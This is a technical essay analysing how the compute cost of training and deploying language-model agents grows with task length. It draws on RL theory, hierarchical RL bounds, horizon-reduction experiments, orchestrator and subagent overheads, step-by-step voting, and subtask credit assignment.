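Correct starting states matter for a different reason, which a theorem in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) helps to show. It concerns a worst-case environment in which an agent chooses among $A$ actions at each of $T$ steps. Only one sequence is right, and the agent gets a reward after every $H$ correct steps. Any learning algorithm can be unlucky enough to need at least

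$$T\left\lfloor\frac{T}{H}\right\rfloor\left(\left\lceil\frac{A^H}{2}\right\rceil-1\right)$$

steps. With two actions and 50 steps, that comes to about 28 quadrillion if the only reward is at the end, and about 128,000 if there is one every ten steps. The exponential depends on the gap between rewards and no longer on the total length.

Frequent checks remove the exponential growth in $T$, but for a fixed gap the bound still grows with the square of $T$. The agent has $T/H$ gaps to solve, and each try at a gap takes a full episode of $T$ steps because the agent has to start from the beginning. If it could restart from a saved state just before the gap, each try would take only $H$ steps and the total would grow in proportion to $T$. A developer can copy a code repository or a virtual machine at any point, but saving the state of a negotiation with a customer is much harder.

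The least realistic assumption is that actions succeed or fail independently. Suppose the model succeeds at 99% of actions in half of its attempts and 81% in the other half, perhaps because it picked a poor approach at the start. The average is still 90%, but the model now completes the 50-action task in 30% of its attempts. A success then takes about 165 actions without subtasks and 98 with them, so splitting the task reduces the number of actions by a factor of 1.7 instead of 68.

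Many mistakes don't end the attempt either. If the model noticed every wrong action at once and retried it, 50 correct actions would take about 56 tries with or without subtasks. Real agents fall between this case and one where every mistake ends the attempt. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty without ending it. So 68 is close to the best case for a model at 90% per action, and an agent that recovers well from its mistakes would gain much less.

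### Failures become rare

A first success is only the start of learning. If the agent is to complete the whole task half the time, and nobody checks its subtasks at deployment, each subtask has to become more reliable as the task grows:

| Ten-action subtasks in the task | Success needed on each | Attempts per failure | Bits from separate checks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 87.1% | 8 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 98.6% | 73 | 5.2 |
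| 500 | 99.86% | 722 | 7.6 |

The last column gives the total information from all the checks in one pass through the task. A single reward for the whole task provides one bit in every row. At this level of skill, separate checks still provide more information, but their advantage grows only with the logarithm of the task's length.

The third column is less favourable to splitting. For a task ten times as long to be as reliable overall, each subtask must fail only about a tenth as often, and a model can only correct failures that occur during training. If every subtask needs a different skill, the number of attempts needed for each one therefore grows in proportion to $L$. The number of subtasks also grows with $L$, so the total number of attempts grows with $L^2$, even though no rollout is longer than ten actions. If the same skill recurs throughout the task, every attempt practises it and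 the total grows only with $L$. The earlier estimate that subtask training costs grow linearly assumed that the reliability required of each subtask stays the same.

Checks at deployment would remove this requirement. An agent that can test each subtask and retry it needs only 35% reliability to finish the 50-action task in about 143 actions. The lower reliability means extra actions on every run, but the training cost per skill no longer depends on the length of the whole task. The effect of splitting on the exponent therefore depends partly on whether the verifiers used in training are also available at deployment.

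Separate rewards should also make each update less noisy, because each reward applies only to the $s$ tokens of its own subtask. The number of rollouts needed for a given precision then depends on $s$ instead of $L$, under the same rough argument that led to an exponent of 2 for whole-task training.

But we can't predict actual training costs from that argument. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) explains that the variance of a policy gradient "does not obey a universal horizon-only multiplier", because it also depends on how the terms for different actions correlate, on the baseline, and on the rollouts the model produces.

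### Theorems on learning with a hierarchy

Proofs can replace some of these rough arguments, usually for environments with finitely many states and actions. A state contains everything about the current situation that affects what happens next. Sample complexity is the amount of experience an algorithm needs to find a policy within some small error $\varepsilon$ of the best one.

In *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Wen and colleagues attribute the benefit of hierarchy to subproblems that recur and have few exits. For example, a building might have 100 identical rooms, each with 50 positions. A flat learner, which ignores the structure, has 5,000 positions to learn about. A hierarchical learner can pool its experience from all the rooms and learn about 50. If each room has only two doors, the hierarchical learner also has few outcomes to plan for at the high level.

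Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, put numbers on this for an algorithm that learns both levels at once. Let there be $m$ rooms with $n$ states each, $A$ actions, $h$ steps per subproblem, and $k$ subproblems in a row. When the only reward is for reaching a goal, the number of episodes needed is at most of the order

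$$\text{flat: } \frac{m\,n\,A\,(hk)^2}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{hierarchical: } \frac{n\,A\,(hk)^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

leaving out logarithms. The length of the task is $hk$, and both bounds contain its square. The hierarchy saves a factor of $m$, the number of rooms, and leaves the exponent alone if longer tasks take place in the same building. If a task twice as long passes through twice as many different rooms, $m$ grows with length, and the exponent for episodes drops from 3 to 2. Since each episode also takes $hk$ steps, the exponents for total steps are one higher.

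The hierarchical algorithm needs up to $k^2$ times as many episodes to learn the whole task as to learn a single subproblem. One explanation is that errors in the $k$ subproblems add up, so each part has to be $k$ times more accurate, and statistical estimates need about $k^2$ times as much data for that. The table of rare failures shows the same need for reliability.

The proof requires that a policy that is nearly optimal on its subproblem also finish in nearly the same states as the best policy and earn nearly the same reward in the larger task. Otherwise, the low level could improve on its own reward while the high level learned nothing reliable about what each subproblem leads to. Language-model agents can easily break these conditions. For example, two patches may both pass a unit test but leave very different code for the next subagent to build on.

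How much a hierarchy helps also depends on who supplies it. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) constructs a family of tasks in which a learner without the hierarchy loses reward in proportion to $2^{W/2}$ while it learns, where $W$ is the length of a stretch of the task. This factor is about 1,000 when $W=20$. A learner that already has the right hierarchy needs to plan at only two points, before and after the stretch. But on other tasks in the paper that seem to fit the hierarchy, the learner still falls short of the best policy by an amount that grows with the task's length. More training can't close that gap, because the hierarchy rules out the best policy.

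A further bound covers agents that must learn to reach any goal a user names. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to Robert and colleagues (2023). *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the number of samples that the high level needs as

$$N^{\text{high}} \propto \frac{|\mathcal S|\,|\mathcal G|\,|\Omega|}{(1-\gamma^n)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

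Here $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal G|$ count the states and goals, and $|\Omega|$ counts the subtasks the high level can choose from. Each subtask lasts $n$ actions. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ stands in for the task's length $L$.

With one-action subtasks, the formula gives roughly the same number of samples as learning without subtasks, which grows as $L^3$. When subtasks of $n$ actions are much shorter than the whole task, $1-\gamma^n$ is about $n/L$, and the number of samples the high level needs becomes proportional to $(L/n)^3$. Subtasks of ten actions therefore reduce the high level's samples about a thousandfold. Each sample takes ten actions to collect, so the number of actions falls about a hundredfold.

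That is a large constant factor, but the exponent is still 3 for any fixed $n$. It falls only if the subtasks lengthen along with the task. For example, if $n$ grows as the square root of $L$, the number of actions needed to train the high level grows as $L^2$. The low level then has longer subtasks to learn, but the number of actions it needs grows more slowly than $L^2$ if it also scales with the cube of subtask length. A developer who keeps every subtask short would not lower the exponent unless they added more levels of hierarchy.

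Having too many subtasks to choose from can also cancel the saving. With two possible actions at each step, there are 1,024 ten-step sequences, and if the high level needs a separate subtask for each one, the hierarchy takes more samples than a flat policy. The bound is therefore favourable partly because the set of reusable subtasks is small.

### Theorems in which length hardly matters

A second group of results casts doubt on whether learning a task without splitting it takes so many attempts. *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the total reward in an episode is at most 1, the number of episodes needed grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion with a near-optimal algorithm.

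The intuition is that a bad decision can reduce the total reward by at most 1, however long the episode. A longer episode also visits the same table of states more often, so the learner sees more examples of what each action does. Every episode still has to run to its end, so the total number of steps grows roughly in proportion to length. If these theorems described language-model agents, and each step had a fixed cost, the cost of training on undivided tasks would already grow with length with an exponent near 1. Splitting could then lower the constant factor but would hardly lower the exponent.

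The total reward in agent training is usually at most 1, so that condition usually holds. But the theorems also assume that the table of states and its rules stay the same as the horizon grows, and they let the number of episodes grow with the number of states. A language model's state is the text in its context, so the number of possible states grows with the horizon. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^t$ possible texts of length $t$, and two long rollouts will almost never pass through the same one. Extra steps therefore give the learner new states and hardly any repeated observations of old ones.

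In that situation, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the horizon. *Bilinear Classes* (2021) proves this using an environment shaped like a binary tree, with $2^h$ states at level $h$. Fifty levels contain about a quadrillion states, and perhaps only one of them leads to the reward.

Such a bound leaves out what a language model has learned before reinforcement learning begins. Pre-training lets it treat two differently worded histories as the same situation, and it may start with 90% accuracy per action where a learner without pre-training would be guessing. The hierarchical theorems leave this out too, since they also count states in a table. Fresh contexts might bring agents somewhat closer to the theorems' assumptions, because a short brief can reduce many different histories to similar inputs. But experiments are needed to show whether learning one subtask teaches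 a model how to do the next.

### Varying the length and nothing else

Longer tasks are usually harder in other ways too, which makes the effect of length difficult to isolate. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) constructs tasks that differ only in the number of actions needed for success. The decision rules and reasoning structure stay the same, so an agent that can make each decision in the short version already has the reasoning it needs for the long one.

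Increasing the length alone made reinforcement learning severely unstable, which is good evidence that length itself is an obstacle. Kim and colleagues attribute the instability to both problems in the arithmetic above: the agent rarely finds a successful sequence, and the final reward doesn't show which of its decisions were responsible.

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* tests two ways of reducing the number of decisions, on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, and web navigation. Macro actions bundle several steps into one decision, as if a Rush Hour player could slide a car three squares in a single move. Subgoals divide the overall goal into nearer targets. The paper reports that both made training more stable and improved performance.

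The same success formula explains why macro actions can work without a verifier for each subtask. If each decision covers five steps, a 50-step task needs only ten decisions. At 90% success per decision, the agent completes the task 35% of the time, compared with 0.5% if it decides each step separately. Bundling helps as long as the agent gets a bundle right more than 59% of the time, which is its success rate on five separate steps. So part of the benefit credited to hierarchy may come from giving the agent better tools. Estimating an exponent from such gains would require comparing the compute needed to reach the same success rate at several lengths.

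Some of the difficulty of long tasks also comes from the training method. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) uses Sudoku puzzles that need at least 5, 10 or 15 actions, and Kim and colleagues' definition of step accuracy. It trains with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the model's parameters and favour those that earn higher rewards. The update has no separate term for each action, so it avoids one source of noise that grows with the number of turns. Mistakes still compound, and a final reward is still harder to earn on a longer puzzle. A better estimator can therefore reduce the credit problem without splitting the task, but it can't produce successes when the agent has none.

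### Do short tasks teach long ones?

Developers would benefit most if a model trained on short tasks could also handle long ones. In Kim and colleagues' study, models trained with reduced horizons generalised better to longer versions of their tasks. Agents trained on shorter tasks could often solve longer ones with no further training. If this held for real work, developers could leave out most long rollouts, and training cost might grow more slowly than task length.

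*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports much poorer transfer. A 1.7-billion-parameter model learned from worked examples to complete every four-action workflow correctly, in all five training runs, each with a different random seed. It then completed 25% of eight-action workflows and no sixteen-action workflows.

The accuracy of its individual actions shows where the failures came from. Given a correct history, the model chose the right action after the fourth stage 68.8% of the time in the eight-action workflows and 50.4% of the time in the sixteen-action ones. Four perfect actions followed by four at 68.8% should succeed 22% of the time, close to the 25% observed. Four followed by twelve at 50.4% should succeed about once in 3,700 attempts. The simple multiplication works well here. (It works less well for the untrained model, for which it predicts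 3% on the four-action workflows, against an actual 10%.)

So the model failed mainly because its accuracy fell at positions it had never practised. Perfect accuracy on the short task was a poor predictor of accuracy later in the long one, whereas the calculation with subtasks assumes that $p$ stays the same throughout. Training directly on the longer workflows improved the results.

The two studies differ in ways that may explain their disagreement. Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning on tasks built to require the same decisions at every length. The workflow model learned by imitation, and in longer workflows it also had to track more and larger files and records. The workflow experiment doesn't separate the effect of this extra material from the effect of taking more actions. If the extra material was the cause, starting each subtask with a fresh context and a good summary might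 keep later subtasks similar to earlier ones, which would help training on short tasks carry over to long ones. If the later actions needed different knowledge, shorter contexts wouldn't provide it.

### A billion recorded steps

Another possible remedy for long tasks is more data. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, using offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and makes no new attempts. They recorded up to one billion steps for each of four simulated robot tasks, a thousand times as many as usual. In one task, the agent moves eight cubes into place with a robot arm, and in another it steers a humanoid body through a giant maze. In the other two, it uses the arm to press buttons in versions of the puzzle Lights Out.

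None of the four standard methods tested could solve all the tasks, even with a billion steps. All four failed completely on the eight cubes, and on other tasks their success rates often stopped rising far below 100%. Larger models didn't fix this. One with 591 million parameters, 35 times the usual size, took eight days to train and did better on some tasks but still didn't master them.

The recordings did contain enough information. The same methods could solve versions of the tasks with fewer objects when trained on recordings made by the same scripts, and methods that shorten the horizon did much better on the full tasks with the original small model. But removing objects makes a task simpler as well as shorter, so the comparison with fewer objects doesn't isolate the effect of length the way Kim and colleagues did.

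Park and colleagues therefore added a smaller test, a combination lock with 512 states in a row. In each state, one of two actions is correct, and the other sends the agent back to the start. Many offline methods learn to estimate the value of each state from the estimated value of the next one, so an error near the end of the lock can pass backwards through hundreds of estimates and grow on the way. In their experiments, this build-up of errors correlated strongly with poor performance. Estimating from the state eight steps ahead would reduce the number of successive estimates from 512 to 64.

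The paper's own method, SHARSA, shortens both the chain of value estimates and the sequence of decisions that the policy has to learn. It scaled best among the methods compared. For these robots, shortening the effective horizon produced gains that a thousand times more data had not.

The result transfers only partly to language models. Simple policy-gradient training uses the actual reward at the end of a rollout, so it has no chain of value estimates where errors could build up. Its problem is noise, which more rollouts average out, though this takes increasing amounts of compute. Training with a value model can suffer from both accumulated errors and noise. Park and colleagues also deliberately removed obstacles such as camera images and gaps in the data, so their experiment shows what can go wrong even under favourable conditions.

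Nidadala and Guthi prove that offline learning from fixed-length segments can lose information that no amount of further data will recover. Suppose the first segment of a task displays a password and the last one requires it. No single segment contains both, so a learner that sees only separate segments can't discover the connection. If a language-model agent's task were split this way, the hand-off between subtasks would have to include the password. The proof gives a reason to be careful about where to split a task, but it doesn't establish how often real tasks depend on such connections.

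### Subgoals that the agent chooses

The arithmetic at the start applies to a task that someone has already divided well. Without that division, an agent must also learn how to divide the task. In *Act More, Decide Less* (2026), agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning decided how many actions to take before looking at the result. Some went back to single actions, and others committed to sequences so long that they failed more often. The difficulty was learning where each sequence should end.

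In text-based simulations of household tasks and science experiments, the paper's remedy, SPACE, matched the final performance of the best competing method in 26.6% of the training steps. It also made 7.4% to 78.9% fewer decisions. The saving in training steps comes from longer actions within one undivided task.

In *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent names its own subgoals. At every turn, one model decides whether to keep or replace its current subgoal, writes the subgoal down, and picks an action. The only reward comes from the task itself, and no verifier checks the subgoals.

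Splitting a task into subgoals changes how training assigns credit. When a subgoal ends, a value model estimates how well the rest of the task will go. Actions inside the subgoal get credit based on that estimate and the rewards they earned, so luck later in the task affects their credit less. Peng and colleagues prove that this credit varies no more than it does under a standard method without subgoals, and varies less if the subgoals carry extra information about future rewards. The proof assumes perfect value estimates. It also compares the two methods on tasks of the same length, so it doesn't show that the advantage grows as tasks get longer.

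With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER succeeded on 97.4% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and 83.3% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The best earlier method, GiGPO, scored 90.8% and 75.2%. HiPER passed 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, while two common methods that don't split tasks into subtasks needed about 140.

A good part of HiPER's improvement over GiGPO comes from asking the agent to state its subgoals. On ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this prompt change alone raised GiGPO's score from 86.7% to 91.1%, compared with 95.3% for HiPER. On tasks that require finding and placing two objects, GiGPO with the new prompt scored 92.9%, slightly above HiPER's 91.3%. HiPER's method of assigning credit therefore added about four points overall, but no measurable gain on these two-object tasks, which are among the task types with the most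 dependent parts.

All methods trained for 150 epochs with the same hyperparameters, but they may have used different amounts of compute, because HiPER's agent writes a subgoal and a switching decision at every turn, and its value model needs training too. The 2.8-fold saving in training steps could be larger or smaller in FLOPs, depending on how many tokens each step used.

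## What do coordination and hand-offs add to the cost?

HiPER's agent keeps its subgoals in its own context, so it never has to explain the rest of the task to another agent. An orchestrator has to brief any subagent that starts with a fresh context, then read its output. These hand-offs use compute every time the whole task runs, in deployment and in training rollouts. If the orchestrator is itself a model, training it to divide the work can take additional compute.

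### The orchestrator's reading load

Suppose a task takes $T$ tokens of work in subtasks of $c$ tokens, and each subagent sends back a report of $s$ tokens. (In this section $s$ is the length of a report, not of a subtask.) There are $T/c$ reports, so the orchestrator reads

$$\frac{T}{c}\times s = T\,\frac{s}{c}$$

tokens. With ten million tokens of work, subtasks of 100,000 tokens and reports of 2,000, it reads 100 reports, or 200,000 tokens. That is 2% of the work, and the share $s/c$ stays the same however long the task gets.

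A task of 100 million tokens produces 1,000 reports totaling two million tokens. This is still 2% of the task's tokens, but reading them all in a single context takes a lot of compute because of attention. At width 8,192, the earlier formula for compute per rollout puts it at 21% of the compute for all the subtasks together, compared with 3% for the shorter task.

Adding a middle layer of ten coordinators removes the problem. Each coordinator reads 100 reports and sends one 2,000-token report to the top orchestrator, which reads only 20,000 tokens. The total rises slightly, to 2.02% of the work, but no coordinator's context exceeds 200,000 tokens.

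| Tokens of work | Reports from subagents | Compute for reading, one orchestrator | Compute for reading, at most 100 reports each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 million | 100 | 3% of the subtasks' compute | 3% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 21% | 3% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 203% | 3% |

With enough layers, reading fixed-size reports adds a small constant percentage to the cost and doesn't change the exponent. The orchestrators also write the briefs, which adds another constant percentage if the briefs are also a fixed size.

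It's much less certain that reports can stay a fixed size. A subagent's report compresses its work 50-fold, while a middle coordinator's report compresses ten million tokens of work 5,000-fold. If a good report had to be 2% as long as all the work beneath it, each middle coordinator would send 200,000 tokens to the top orchestrator. The top orchestrator would then have to read two million tokens in one context, as it would without the middle layer.

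Extra layers also make details more likely to get lost. When one subagent discovers a fact that another needs, the fact passes through two hand-offs under a single orchestrator, a report from the first subagent and a brief to the second. With a middle layer, it may pass through four. If each hand-off preserves the fact 95% of the time, it reaches the second subagent about 90% of the time with two hand-offs and 81% with four.

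### Repeating the background

Subagents need some of the information the orchestrator already has, such as a project's coding conventions. If each brief contains 5,000 tokens of shared background, 100 subagents process 500,000 tokens of it, or 5% of the ten million tokens of work. Like the reports' share, this share stays constant as long as the background stays the same length.

But the background may grow with the project. Suppose every brief has to describe each part of the project in 50 tokens. With 100 parts, each brief still has 5,000 tokens of background. With 1,000 parts, each has 50,000, and the subagents together read 50 million tokens of background for 100 million tokens of work. With 2,000 parts, the background equals the work, at 200 million tokens each. The total background grows with the square of the number of parts.

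If every brief opens with the same background, prefix caching avoids reprocessing it, but each new token still attends to it. At a model width of 8,192, adding 50,000 tokens of background to a 100,000-token subtask raises its compute by about 88% without caching and 50% with it. Caching therefore lowers the constant factor, but the growth remains quadratic. Shorter briefs that let subagents look up what they need would avoid that growth, but each lookup would take extra turns.

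### Parts that have to agree with each other

In some tasks, the parts can each be correct and still not fit together. If every part has to be reconciled with every other, a task with $n$ parts has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs to reconcile, which is 4,950 for 100 parts and 499,500 for 1,000.

Suppose a model checks each pair of parts in a separate context by reading both parts' 2,000-token reports. For 100 parts, it reads 19.8 million tokens, about twice as many as the work itself uses. For 1,000 parts, it reads about two billion, twenty times as many as the work uses. The total therefore soon grows with the square of the task's length.

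An orchestrator that has all 100 reports in one context can compare them while reading only 200,000 tokens. Attention compute still grows quadratically with context length, but it is small at this length. The model may not detect every conflict in one reading.

Most real projects don't require comparing every part with every other. If each part depends on at most five others, 100 parts have at most 250 dependent pairs and 1,000 parts have at most 2,500, so the maximum grows in proportion to length. An ordinary program can also find many of the conflicts. The files in Sumner's Bun translation form more than a million pairs, but the compiler reported only around eleven errors per file. The models had to fix those errors, but they didn't have to compare every pair of files. How coordination costs grow depends largely on how many other parts each part affects, and on whether an ordinary program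 can identify them.

### What subagents cost at deployment

*Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using the same written expertise, without any training. The expertise is stored in skill packages, which are folders of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. An agent can either load the instructions into its own context and follow them, or start a subagent that works from them in a fresh context and returns only the result.

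Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested agents with and without subagents on 64 of the 87 long tasks in a benchmark called SkillsBench. With GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.6, two of the stronger models, using subagents shortened the longest context in a run on over 80% of the tasks. Total token use was substantially higher, because each subagent's brief had to repeat information the main agent already had. With weaker models, subagents shortened the longest context less and sometimes lengthened it. The researchers attribute this to single agents giving up early, which kept their contexts short.

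Splitting a task among subagents can use more tokens but less compute. For a model of width 8,192, four contexts of 75,000 tokens contain 50% more tokens in total than one context of 200,000, but need about 13% less compute. A customer who pays a flat price per token would pay more for the subagents, even if the company running the model spent slightly less.

Subagents also solved more tasks, but only with skill packages that stated what input each job needed and what output it would return. With the benchmark's original packages, which rarely did so, loading the instructions into the main context worked as well or better. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had produced the clearer packages from successful runs of the same tasks, so they could test only 64 tasks. Comparing tokens per run leaves out the tokens used in those earlier runs. A developer could spread these over many uses if the same kind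 of job recurs.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of multi-agent system in 260 combinations of model, system and benchmark. Their averages across six benchmarks show how much extra interaction each system needed:

| System | Turns per task | Extra turns | Success rate | Success per token, single agent = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
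| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents, results merged | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% | 0.63 |
| Agents that debate as peers | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% | 0.35 |
| Orchestrator with subagents | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% | 0.32 |
| Orchestrator, with messages between peers | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% | 0.20 |

The overheads are measured in turns, and it's unclear how they translate into tokens. Kim, Gu and colleagues say they gave every system the same total number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial. But the orchestrator system had nearly the same success rate as the single agent and only about a third of its success per token, which implies that it used about 3.1 times as many tokens. The reported total may not include messages between agents.

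In their fit, turns grow with the number of agents $n$ as $(n+0.5)^{1.724}$. This exponent describes adding agents to tasks of a given size, whereas the derivation above adds subagents because there is more work. The fit also mixes different kinds of system. With three agents, independent agents took 11.4 turns and debating agents took 26.1. For an orchestrator that exchanges $r$ rounds of messages with $n$ subagents, they count $r\times n$ messages, which grows linearly with $n$ unless more subagents also require more rounds. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that research has mostly studied communication and the number of agents separately, with little systematic work on how the two jointly affect performance.

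The results behind these averages vary widely between tasks. On financial analysis, an orchestrator with subagents raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because subagents could study regulation, company filings and operations separately. If the average turn counts apply to this task, each success still took about twice as many turns as with a single agent. On a planning benchmark set in Minecraft, the same system lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item in three turns. The multi-agent system assigned one subagent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

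Overheads measured on a seven-turn task may not hold for a task of several thousand turns. In such a short task, a brief and a report take up a large share of the work, and the single agent's context has hardly grown. We can infer from these overheads that splitting short tasks is often wasteful, but we can't infer how the overhead changes with task length.

The study's most robust statistical result is that adding agents tended to lower performance once the single agent's success rate passed about 45%. As models improve, dividing a task among agents may therefore stop helping and only add to the cost.

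Anthropic's advice to its customers fits this pattern. *Building agents* (October 2026) recommends considering whether to move routers, planners and specialist subagents back into the main agent's loop, with instructions and tools that the agent loads as needed. In comparisons across several companies' deployments, a single agent with skills frequently produced better results than a design with subagents, often at lower cost and with less delay. One company's customer-facing agent contained about a dozen specialists, which made its tone inconsistent and its answers slow. Anthropic also warns against giving every team its own subagent, which makes the agent's structure copy the company's organisation chart.

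Anthropic still recommends subagents when a growing context measurably harms a single agent, or when several jobs can run in parallel in contexts that can be discarded afterwards. It also recommends them when one agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions. The first two conditions are common in very long tasks, so the advice doesn't contradict the results on SkillsBench. In one of those experiments, on a small model, the best arrangement kept the routing steps in the main context and used subagents only for jobs with clear inputs and outputs.

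### Paying to check every step

Checking can cost more at deployment than passing messages does. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) split a task as finely as possible and checked every step by voting. The system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes $2^{20}-1$ moves, or just over a million. It used models that others had already trained, so all its costs came at deployment.

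For each move, MAKER gives a model the current position in a fresh context and prompts it for the next move. It repeats the prompt until one answer has come up $k$ more times than any other. That answer also contains the new position, which is the hand-off to the next step. MAKER discards suspicious answers, such as those in the wrong format, because a formatting mistake often accompanies a reasoning mistake.

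If each vote is correct with probability $p$, and all wrong votes go to the same rival answer, the correct move wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Each extra vote of required lead divides the chance of a wrong move by about $p/(1-p)$, which is 99 when $p$ is 99%. The lead needed for a whole task therefore grows only with the logarithm of its length, and the average number of calls per step is about $k/(2p-1)$. For a 90% chance of finishing without a single error, this gives:

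| Steps in the task | Lead needed at 99% per call | Calls per step | Lead needed at 90% per call | Calls per step |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 2 | 2.0 | 5 | 6.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 4.1 | 8 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 5 | 5.1 | 11 | 13.8 |

If the model is right 99% of the time, a task a million times as long needs about two and a half times as many calls per step. Total deployment cost grows as $L\log L$, slightly faster than the task's length $L$.

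Making these extra calls at deployment can lower the reliability that training has to reach. With voting, a model that gets 99% of calls right is good enough. Without voting, it would have to make fewer than one mistake in about nine and a half million calls to have the same 90% chance of finishing a million steps. Training to that reliability could take an enormous number of attempts, because failures would be so rare. The developer's saving on training is made once, while whoever runs the system pays for four calls per step on every run.

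The calculation depends on mistakes varying from one call to the next. If the model is more likely to choose a particular wrong move than the right one in even one of the million positions, voting will usually select the wrong move there, and requiring a larger lead makes that more likely. Meyerson and colleagues also knew in advance how to divide the puzzle into steps, and a short description of the position contained everything the next call needed. They counted votes by exact match, which works for puzzle moves. But two correct patches to a program will rarely be identical, so a developer would need another program or model to check whether they are equivalent, which would add cost and errors.

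### Grading subtasks during training

Training with rewards for each subtask also takes extra work, and Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured how long that work takes in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*. Their agent attempts the whole task in one context, so the method saves nothing by starting subtasks in fresh contexts. The subtasks are fixed lists of skills, such as finding the right objects or putting actions in the right order.

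After each rollout, the same model grades every skill from 1 to 5 and identifies the turn that decided how well that skill went. The training program divides the final reward among the skills according to these grades, then compares each share with the average for that skill across the group of rollouts. An agent that collected the right materials but misread the experiment can therefore get credit for collecting the materials and a penalty for the misreading. Because the grades only divide the reward, the model can't raise its total by grading itself generously. For some failed rollouts, the model also writes a diagnosis and tries again from the turn where the attempt went wrong.

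Terzolo and colleagues compared this with ordinary training, using a model with 4 billion parameters and four tasks:

| Task | Average turns | Ordinary step | Step with subtask grades | Ratio | Time spent grading |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HotpotQA, questions needing several facts | 5 | 69.5 s | 157.0 s | 2.3 | 25.8 s |
| DeepResearch, long research answers | 8 | 163.4 s | 267.9 s | 1.6 | 24.3 s |
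| FrozenLake, a grid with hidden holes | 10 | 49.8 s | 119.0 s | 2.4 | 22.2 s |
| ScienceWorld, simulated experiments | 38 | 294.4 s | 262.2 s | 0.89 | 25.3 s |

Grading took about 25 seconds per step on every task. That is 37% of the time an ordinary step took on HotpotQA but only 9% on ScienceWorld, so grading added proportionally less time as rollouts got longer.

The step was faster on ScienceWorld, however, because the new method ran fewer complete rollouts. Ordinary training ran ten per task, while the new method ran six and up to three retries. On ScienceWorld, the retries started late enough in the task to take only 22% as much generation time as the original attempts. Generation time fell by 51 seconds, more than the time grading added. Ordinary training with fewer complete rollouts would also have run faster, so the ratio of 0.89 isn't evidence that assigning credit by subtask makes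 training on long tasks faster.

The final scores compare the two methods after the same number of training steps. On FrozenLake, subtask grading raised the score by 9.8 points, but its 312 steps took 10.3 hours, in which ordinary training could have run about 745. Terzolo and colleagues left a comparison at equal budgets to future work. The best evidence for their method comes from ScienceWorld, where it scored 11.5 points higher after 29.1 hours than ordinary training did after 32.7 hours on the same hardware. On the other two tasks, their method took much longer to train, and its gains were small enough to be noise.

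### Training the orchestrator

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a rare public example of an industrial orchestrator trained by reinforcement learning. Moonshot says that when deployed, the model can direct up to 100 subagents over up to 1,500 coordinated steps. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains how the team kept the training manageable.

Training updates only the orchestrator. The subagents are fixed earlier versions of the model, and their outputs count as observations, like the results of a tool call. The team chose this design because the final result is weak evidence of how well any single subagent did, and because training both levels together was likely to be unstable.

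Freezing the subagents also reduces compute, since the update can skip their tokens. An update takes roughly three times as many FLOPs per token as generation, so skipping it can cut the compute for those tokens by up to a factor of four. But the subagents still have to run, so eight rollouts of a ten-million-token task generate 80 million subagent tokens and give the orchestrator eight rewards for the final result. The team reduced compute further by starting with small subagents and switching to larger ones later. If the small ones use a tenth as many weights per token, each early rollout takes about a tenth as much compute. Both savings are constant factors, so they don't change how compute grows with task length.

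The orchestrator also had to learn to use its subagents. When rewarded only for the result of the whole task, it could end up doing everything itself, so the team added a reward for starting subagents. This encouraged it to start many of them without dividing the task sensibly, so the team added another reward for finished subtasks. Over the course of training, the team reduced both extra rewards to zero.

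The training limits what the report calls critical steps. For each stage of a task, these are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent:

$$\text{critical steps}=\sum_t\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}+\max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

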